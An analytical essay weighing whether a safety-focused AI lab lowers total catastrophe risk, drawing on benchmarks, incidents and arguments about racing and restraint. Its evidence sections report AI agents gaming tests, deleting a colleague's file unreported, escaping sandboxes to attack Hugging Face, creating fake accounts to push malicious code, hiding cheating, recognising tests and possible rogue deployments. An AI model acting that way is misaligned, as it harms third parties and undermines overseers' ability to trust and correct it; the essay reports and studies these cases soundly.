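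Independent assessors could make part of the judgment instead of the lab. In the scenario from which Gan takes his figures, outside experts estimate the risk from each company and the government caps it, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Such assessors could estimate *L* by examining a lab's models and safeguards. *R*, *a* and *b* would be much harder to check, because they depend on what other companies would have done if the lab had never built anything.

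## Evidence on whether a safety-focused lab lowers the total risk

Most of the published evidence on the formula's five quantities concerns *L* and *R*, the risks from the lab's own system and from a rival's, because outsiders can test models and compare them. But these tests cover only existing models, and *L* and *R* are the risks from a future system powerful enough to be decisive. The evidence on *a* and *b*, the lab's effects on its rivals' haste and care, is mostly historical and depends on judgments about what would have happened without the lab.

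### Whether the lab's models are safer

The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, or getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself, in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

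| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models, which anyone can download | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, and both companies say they build AI partly to make it safer. This somewhat supports the labs' argument. But *R* depends on which rival would build the decisive system if the lab abstained. These figures suggest that Anthropic's presence helps if xAI would otherwise take its place, and that it doesn't if OpenAI would.

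The ranking near the top is also uncertain. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, and the upper end is just below Gemini 4 Neon's score. Models from the same company also differ a great deal. Anthropic's rate fell by ten percentage points between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, more than the gap between its best model and Google's.

Models rank differently on different hazards. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. On misuse, Gray Swan estimated that a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards for chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%. Gray Swan funds its own public tests, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

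Which lab's model does best also depends on the evaluator. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hacking tests, in which a model must find a hidden piece of data without going outside set limits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. With 475 runs per model, the gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance. Forkast reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested before. Within months, another OpenAI model had the best score in Gray Swan's tests.

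AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also finds no clear trend between cheating and capability, and concludes that the rate of cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model. This may be the best news for the labs in any of these tests, because a careful developer could do little about cheating if more capable models always cheated more. Training seems to make a difference, so *L* can be lower than *R*.

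### Incidents during testing

Tests are artificial, so incidents that affect real people might seem a better guide. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR later investigated and, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), found that about 700 agents had attacked the company over six days, not one or two as people had first believed. About 1,200 agents had swapped more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while trying to work out how to beat the benchmark.

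OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 21 July, and nine days later Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. Anthropic found a fourth in August. In each case, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it broke into somebody's real system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search from roughly 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

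AISI had an incident in the same month. On 28 July its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately run the tests with internet access and without the developers' cyber safeguards. It had not told the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

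This incident allows a nearly fair comparison, because AISI gave several models the same challenge. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which means the other models did so in one of their 79. On this challenge, the model from the best-known safety-focused lab therefore behaved much worse than the others.

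One challenge is too little evidence for a general conclusion. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found similar failures in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because the newer models were trained better or because they are better at recognising a test.

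Incident counts are a poor way to compare the safety of AI companies, because companies find more incidents when they look harder. Anthropic would have reported three incidents instead of four if it had stopped after its first search, and a company that never searched could report none. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically.

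METR has come closest to comparing the companies' unreleased models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made one robust against serious efforts to shut it down. However, METR depends on the companies' goodwill and says it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between them. The evaluator best placed to estimate the difference between *L* and *R* therefore chose not to publish an estimate. Outsiders would learn more from a repeat of the exercise, with permission to name and rank the companies, than from another public benchmark.

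### Why these results say little about catastrophe

Cheating tests measure how models behave when little is at stake. None of the models tested could have caused a catastrophe by cheating, so the results are much weaker evidence of how a model that could cause one would behave.

The rates also depend heavily on the instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. That drop is larger than the difference in cheating rates between many companies. However, four models cheated more when warned against it, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

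An AI agent's behaviour also depends on the agents around it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Agents that score well when a developer tests them one at a time could therefore behave quite differently when thousands of them work together.

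Models increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's published account of how it tested the model, describes an audit in which an investigator used tools for reading the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, these readings linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company barely estimates how much this belief changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

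Suspecting a test can make a model behave worse, contrary to the obvious fear that it behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked people after reasoning, on poor grounds, that the people were simulated. They add that it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, so its suspicion does not fully excuse the attacks.

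Asking the model what it did doesn't solve the problem either, because AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

Experiments could remove part of this uncertainty. Researchers could suppress a model's internal signs of test awareness, repeat the test, and publish how the results change for several companies' models. They could also test large groups of agents with real tools in well-sealed environments. Neither experiment would show how a much more capable system will behave. Nobody has a defensible estimate of the size of *R* − *L*. For small-scale cheating, its sign is fairly clear if the rival is xAI and doubtful if the rival is OpenAI. For catastrophe, its sign is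 unknown for any rival.

### Whether safety-minded researchers sped up the race

Critics of the labs have a stronger case when they argue from history than when they argue from models. They say people worried about AI did more than almost anyone else to start the current race, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

Much of the evidence comes from the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025). Dario Amodei, who then led safety work at OpenAI, wanted a language model good enough for people to discuss human values with. So he worked with Alec Radford, who had built the first GPT model, to train larger and larger versions, reaching 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with GPT-2 in 2019. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the results, so that it would have time to make them safe. For GPT-3, he wanted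 to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when most large models needed a few dozen. Some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. In January 2020, Amodei and three other future founders of Anthropic had also published a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters. Critics say the paper showed competitors how to build more capable models. Publishing it is hard to reconcile with wanting time to work on safety.

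Rivals reacted at different speeds. According to Hao, DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. At Google, Jeff Dean urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but the company's leaders did not act until ChatGPT alarmed them at the end of 2022. Meta's leaders were also uninterested until then, and Chinese investors began to fund very large models only after ChatGPT showed that they might make money. Some critics guess that a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later without OpenAI.

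The labs' defenders reply that someone would have tried a very large transformer eventually. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, and published it in 2017, and chips were getting cheaper. Sam Altman argued in February 2023 that building powerful AI sooner could even be safer, because waiting would let unused computing power build up and lead to a more sudden jump in AI capabilities later. Anthropic's founders can add that they left OpenAI well before it released ChatGPT. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race.

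The first reply shows that someone would probably have built these models, but not that they would have done so in the same year. Google had the design, the data and the chips, but its leaders still waited. The story about Claude is more awkward for both sides, because it is evidence of real restraint by Anthropic, but that restraint bought very little time. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later and the race began anyway. Altman's argument is weaker now than in 2023, since companies have been buying chips as fast as they can and leave few idle.

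GPT-3 and the scaling laws belong to OpenAI's record, not Anthropic's, even though some of Anthropic's founders were responsible for them. Estimating *a* for Anthropic means estimating how much faster OpenAI, Google and others have gone since 2021 because Claude exists. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, so *a* is probably positive, but there is no good public evidence of how large it is. A person deciding whether to trust Anthropic's founders may reasonably hold GPT-3 against them, but it would be a mistake to count it as part of the company's own effect on the race.

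Records of decisions inside rival companies would help most. If Google's board papers showed that the company had released a model earlier than planned, or cut its testing short, because of a Claude release, that would be direct evidence for *a*. Musk's lawsuit against Altman made some of OpenAI's early emails public, but other internal records may stay private for a long time.

### Whether others would get there anyway

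Current evidence supports the claim that AI would still reach today's level of capability if one lab withdrew. Open-weight models are the best test of this because their developers mostly trail the leading companies by a gap that analysts can measure.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmark scores | About 3 months for a Chinese model, 6 for an American one |
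| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | An index of general capability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the researcher Sebastian Raschka compared open-weight models with the best closed models on public sale, which people can use but not download. The research group Epoch AI puts the gap in general capability at four months, which it describes as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap in cyber capability has been shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at six to ten months through most of 2025.

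Public benchmarks probably make the followers look better than they are, because developers can train for them. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

Even ten months is not long. If Anthropic had never built a frontier model, OpenAI and Google would still be building them, well ahead of the open-weight developers. Gray Swan dated its reports on the two companies' newest flagship models 17 and 18 November 2026. With three or four companies close together at the front, a quarter to a third might be a sensible starting value for *p*, the chance that the lab itself builds the decisive system, but it is only a guess.

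Yet a short lag does not show how fast the followers would progress without the leaders. They learn from the leaders' published methods, copy their products, and can train on their models' answers, so they may be keeping up because of this help rather than because they are equally capable. Hao's account of China and Google suggests that the help mattered a lot in 2022. It probably matters less now that many companies know the methods and have the money, but nobody has established how much of the short lag it explains.

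A natural experiment would be the best way to test whether a safety-focused lab lowers the total risk. If a leading company stopped or slowed for long enough, analysts could see whether its rivals slowed as well. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run is too short to provide much evidence, since forecasters expect it to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Analysts could also compare areas where the leaders publish their methods with areas where they keep them secret. If followers lagged much further behind on the secret methods, that would suggest they depend on the leaders.

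The lag also affects how much a careful lab can achieve by restricting its own models. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence partnership warned that AI was speeding up cyber attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that such capabilities could no longer be kept from malicious people, because freely available models had nearly caught up. Attackers can choose the least protected model that is good enough for their purpose. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model only a few months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's, refused none of the dangerous hacking and biology tasks it was given.

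A lead of a few months can still matter, because it can be enough time to repair a serious weakness. But defenders benefit only if they can install the repair before attackers get a capable model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how a later model, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users.

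SaferAI's result also strengthens part of the labs' argument. It is evidence that some rivals would release powerful models with almost no protection, which makes *R* higher for misuse. But those models would remain available alongside a careful lab's model, so a careful lab may do little to reduce misuse unless it can persuade or outcompete the developers who release them.

### Whether rivals copied safety practices

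Safety frameworks are the clearest candidate for a race to the top. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised stronger safeguards as its models reached set levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework the following May. At a summit in Seoul later that month, 16 companies promised to do something similar. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish a framework.

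Anthropic was the first of the leading companies to publish such a policy, and others followed within months, so some copying seems likely. But Anthropic shares the credit with METR, a non-profit that had helped develop the idea and recommended it to the whole industry, and with the British government, which had asked leading companies for their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. Both could have pressed for such policies even if Anthropic had never built a frontier model, though companies may have found the request easier to accept after a competitor had shown that it could be done.

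Some of the promises did not last. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate, citing competition as one reason. Companies that watch one another closely can copy weaker commitments as easily as stronger ones.

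Publishing a framework is also much easier than running good tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies. It records that Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the model version it released, and tested for two levels of biological danger but not for chemical danger. In the wider index that includes this comparison, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. Meta and xAI, which had both published frameworks by then, received Ds. If rivals had copied Anthropic's practices as readily as its framework, the grades should be closer together.

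Practices also spread between companies for reasons that have little to do with which company cares most about safety. In August 2026, OpenAI released its own report on the Hugging Face attack alongside METR's independent review, and in the same month Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR. It is hard to say which company led. METR does not build frontier models, but it deals with all the large American developers and may spread good practice more effectively than any one of them.

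So *b* is probably above zero, since a few practices have spread and one has become law. It is unknown how much they reduced anyone's risk. An index that scored the same detailed practices every six months, and recorded who adopted each one first and why, would allow a better estimate. It would especially help to know which practices companies adopted before any government required them, and which ones companies kept after those practices became expensive.

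### Research that needed frontier models

Safety-focused labs also claim to produce knowledge that everyone can use. In the formula, this would lower *L* and add to *b* if rivals apply it. The claim requires that the research be useful and that it depend on the lab having built its own frontier model.

Some important safety research can be done by people who don't develop AI models. Vaid used models that other people had built to study how cheating spreads. In the AISI report *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case. They needed a developer's cooperation because one of the four had not yet been released.

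Other work requires deeper access. Anthropic's researchers can read the internal activity of their own models, which is how they found signs that the models recognised tests without saying so. They can also change how a model learns. In August 2026 they published research showing that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously, as Faisal notes. An outsider who can only send questions to a finished model could not run that experiment. Even AISI, a government body, lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when it studied cheating.

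This is a good argument for someone with a frontier model to do safety research, but that need not be a company founded for the purpose. Researchers could work inside Google or OpenAI, or a government could require developers to give outsiders access. Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied internal models for METR's pilot, which shows that voluntary access is possible. The pilot also shows that such access is fragile, because METR let any company withdraw silently and accepted redactions that it might have contested.

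Open-weight models weaken the argument further. Anyone can inspect and retrain them, and they trail the frontier by only a few months. A university that could afford the computing power could therefore learn much of what a lab learns from the inside of its own model, only slightly later. The lab's advantage is a head start, plus whatever it can learn only from training at the largest scale. A four-month head start would matter a great deal if the decisive system were a year away, but very little if it were twenty years away.

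To measure the contribution, one could list the safety methods that several companies now use and check whether the inventors of each needed their own frontier model. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they prefer. Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in 2017 after testing it on simulated robots and Atari games, so they did not need a frontier model to invent it. Companies later used it to make language models more polite, more obedient and much easier to sell. It therefore counts towards *b*, because it made rivals' models safer in some respects, but also towards *a*, because it helped turn those models into products worth racing to build.

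## Whether a less dangerous alternative would do

A lab that lowers the total risk could still be acting wrongly if a less dangerous course would have done as much good. The necessity condition covers this possibility, but it is harder to apply than it looks because the alternatives to leading the race differ in how much danger they add and in how well they would work.

### What necessity requires

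Philosophers have studied this condition most closely in self-defence. In the simplest version, a defender may not kill an attacker if breaking her leg would also stop her. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, shows that this version is inadequate when options differ in their chance of success. Suppose shooting an attacker dead has a 90% chance of saving the defender, while disarming her has a 50% chance and would only break her rib. If he had to do the least harm that might work, he would have to accept a 50% chance of dying. But if he could always choose the most effective proportionate option, he could kill her even if disarming her had an 85% chance of success.

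Lazar compares the options in pairs. For each less harmful alternative, he asks whether the extra protection from the more harmful act justifies its extra risk. The act is necessary only if the answer is yes every time. He gives more weight to risk to a bystander than to risk to an attacker, and he goes by the evidence available to a reasonable person in the defender's position. A defender who shoots because he doesn't know that a hidden button under his desk would raise a barrier still meets the necessity condition.

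Nearly everyone AI endangers is a bystander, so on Lazar's account the risks to them count in full. Ignorance excuses a lab for not using a safety method that no one has discovered, but not for ignoring an option that its critics keep describing.

Lazar judges proportionality by comparing a harmful act with doing no harm at all, even if the agent has no harmless option, whereas necessity involves comparing it only with the options the agent has. For a lab, doing no harm means abstaining. In the earlier example, with its invented numbers, the risk is 20% if the lab abstains. Competing to build the decisive system adds 5.9 percentage points and removes 6.7. Suppose the lab could instead stay some months behind its rivals, adding 2 points and removing 3.5.

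| Option | Risk added | Risk removed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Stay behind | 2 points | 3.5 points | 18.5% |
| Lead | 5.9 points | 6.7 points | 19.2% |

If any net fall in risk is enough for proportionality, leading passes that test. But it fails the necessity test, because it adds 3.9 points more risk than staying behind and removes only 3.2 points more. If staying behind removed only 2.5 points, leading would remove 4.2 points more, and both options would pass both tests. Lazar accepts that several options can satisfy necessity, and lets a defender choose a gentler one that is less likely to work.

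### Four alternatives to leading

An organisation that wants to reduce the risk from AI has at least four alternatives to leading the race. The third row describes an organisation that campaigns for capability restraint instead of building, since a lab can also campaign while it builds. The fourth describes a lab that already has frontier models and stops making new ones.

| Option | Benefits of participation it keeps | Benefits it loses |
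|---|---|---|
| Stay some months behind the frontier | Research on fairly recent models, some revenue, some influence on rivals | Most of the chance of building the decisive system, and early sight of new dangers |
| Research and evaluate without building frontier models | Much safety research and the ability to warn the public | Revenue from models, control over training, and proof that careful building can pay |
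| Work for capability restraint | Influence on governments | Most inside knowledge, and direct influence on how companies build models |
| Stop alone and campaign | Expertise, and safety research on older models | Most income, many staff, and influence as a competitor |

### Staying behind the frontier

Dario Amodei's case for being at the frontier rests on the race to the top, and his main example is recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice.

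None of this obviously requires a lab to be in first place. Amodei says in a note that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. He also says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. If a lab does good mainly by example, it loses less by falling behind than a lab that hopes to build the decisive system itself would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that a company can race to the top from second place. He thinks racing towards superintelligence as well isn't worth it, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

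We don't know how quickly a lab loses influence as it falls behind. A lab six months behind the leader might do more good than it would in the lead if it kept half its influence and put almost no pressure on its rivals. It would do less good if officials and job candidates listen only to the leader. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) counts commercial success as extremely useful for shaping policy, so falling behind would meaningfully reduce a lab's influence on policy.

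A leader might also be able to pause at the most dangerous moment and use its lead for safety research. CA23 believes this is Anthropic's actual strategy, but expects the company's lead to be less than a month. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

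According to Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay close behind the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to think that pushing the frontier forward was desirable. Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in 2026, worries that people who believe their company is the most likely to do good can justify almost any compromise that keeps it ahead.

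### Research and evaluation without frontier models

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that some ways of reducing risk are open only to competitive frontier companies. He said these companies can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to adopt, turn responsibility into a recruiting advantage, and tell the world what the most powerful models can do. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company, both of which are disclosed in the interview.

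Outside evaluators could do more of this in late 2026 than when he spoke. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to employees', including access to its training processes. By November the company had begun working with them. If other developers do the same, an independent organisation could learn and publish much of what a lab learns from its own models. But it could not show that careful building can succeed commercially, which is one of Anthropic's stated aims, and it would need somebody else to build the models.

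A fair comparison must also include what the lab's staff would do if they were not building models. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character, writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without the company. He adds that anyone imagining this should consider what all its current staff might be doing instead. If many of them were testing other companies' models or advising governments, Anthropic's absence would be less of a loss. Research and evaluation add little danger, so under Lazar's test a lab must justify almost all the risk it adds by what it achieves beyond what that work would achieve.

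### Working for capability restraint

Campaigners for restraint try to lower the risk from every developer at once. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so the group thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. It would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that its offer to negotiate was serious, and then try very hard to reach an agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

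Milder restraint may achieve much less. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, because researchers could keep using the previous AI, which was only slightly worse. That is less than the extra year or two that Amodei had written could greatly reduce the risk.

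Carlsmith points out that a lab can help bring about restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting regulation. He also thinks many forms of restraint only buy time for safety research, so some people have to do that research. He is therefore unconvinced by those who think restraint is best pursued from outside the companies because the companies have strong reasons to resist it.

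Karnofsky thinks the risk cannot become low without government policy, but he learned from farm animal welfare campaigns that companies are easier to influence than governments. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs. Many agreed, sometimes after a handful of protesters turned up. He says this approach works only because some measures that help animals are cheap for the companies. Slowing down is expensive for an AI company, so the comparison is a better argument for cheap safeguards than for voluntary restraint.

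### Stopping alone

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop together, with checks that each had done so. It did not propose to pause alone because, according to a summary by Fudan University, a lab that stopped while its competitors advanced would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer.

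Karnofsky expects that if one AI developer withdrew on its own, its rivals would welcome it, since they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to be at the frontier. He thinks that progress would slow somewhat because fewer people would be working on capabilities, but that the overall effect would be bad.

His prediction leaves out how stopping might affect politics. A company's warning is hard to dismiss as marketing when the company has just given up its main source of income. Suppose an enforceable agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%. If the lab in the example campaigned for one while trying to lead, and this gave a 10% chance of an agreement, the total risk would be 17.8%. Stopping would result in the same total risk if it raised the chance of an agreement to 14.8% and the risk without an agreement returned to 20%.

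A rise of less than five points seems small, but stopping might just as easily lower the chance, because officials might lose interest in a company that no longer mattered. There is little evidence either way. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed Anthropic's calls for guardrails after Anthropic announced its six-week training delay. That is some response, though making a statement is much easier than delaying training. A lab could try stopping for a few months before deciding whether to leave for good.

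### Whether the race is a coordination problem

In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the AI companies this way in July. That month, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

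Karnofsky rejects this account of the race. He says too many developers don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, and would keep going even if everyone else stopped. He compares a safety-focused lab to someone in the wilderness surrounded by tigers. A person who tries to kill the tigers isn't breaking an agreement with them, because no agreement was possible.

Since he said this, several of the developers he likened to tigers have asked for a bargain. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's September essay within a day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dissented two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea.

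Agreeing in public commits a company to very little, so this doesn't refute Karnofsky. The companies may also disagree about terms. As Karpf observes, Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and rivals may distrust a plan that would keep it in front. Still, Karnofsky's description now fits some developers better than others. A verified agreement might be enough for those that would slow down if their rivals did, but governments would have to compel the rest.

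### Acting on the policy one wants others to follow

One argument for stopping alone does not depend on persuading anybody. Every lab says it must build because others will, so they all build. Perhaps a lab should ask instead what would happen if everyone who reasons as it does made the same choice. People already think this way about litter, since one dropped wrapper does almost no harm but a park is filthy if everyone drops one. Some decision theorists go further and say that when two agents think alike, one can treat its own choice as settling what the other does, even if neither influences the other. On this view, labs that reason alike should act on the policy they want all of them to follow, which is to stop.

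Carlsmith replies that some developers, and some companies that might join the race, say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does. Their choices are not correlated with a careful lab's, so the lab can't assume that they will stop if it does. He mentions that some theories might imply that a lab should follow the policy these developers would adopt if they had better views, but he finds that less natural.

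Karnofsky accepts the reasoning for litter but denies that it applies to AI. He expects that if everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly, but the overall effect would be bad.

The answer depends on who belongs to the group. If it includes only Anthropic and some worried researchers elsewhere, he may well be right. If the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI meant what they said in September, it includes the leaders of most of the top American labs, and progress would slow a great deal if they withdrew together. A lab could also adopt the less drastic policy of stopping when its main rivals verifiably stop. The existence of developers who intend to race regardless is a good reason not to stop alone, but it isn't a reason to refuse an agreement with the others to stop together, unless those developers are close enough behind to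 overtake everyone who signs it.

### The duty to change the circumstances

Carlsmith puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's whole future in double digits. He does not think its medical and economic benefits currently justify any developer, Anthropic included, in building superintelligence. Even people who care only about themselves would probably do better to wait a few years while safety research improved. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else might build it anyway, and he warns that this justification has bad versions, such as wanting to be involved.

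If he is right, the labs' whole case depends on the necessity condition, and it would fail if governments could reliably stop everyone from building dangerous AI. Amodei also wants AI for its benefits, so he would still have a reason to build it if the race ended, but not to hurry.

The researcher Nate Soares (2026) says in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that he is not sure whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that one can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must do everything in their power to change the circumstances. He complains that when a television interviewer asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject.

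Taken literally, "everything in their power" may be too demanding, since a company that spent all its money and goodwill on one campaign would have none left for the next. But it is hard to deny that a lab whose excuse is that nobody has restrained its rivals must at least make restraint a high priority and not obstruct it.

Anthropic's record on this is mixed. In October the press published a draft federal AI bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. The draft was a variation on the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. The draft left out Amodei's ideas for slowing frontier AI development. Mowshowitz reports that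 Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy.

By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a law that would slow frontier AI development and leave states free to go further in most areas. Critics such as Soares can fairly say that a company that considers restraint urgent should have drafted that bill first. The company's defenders can answer that few companies ask for a law to slow their own product.

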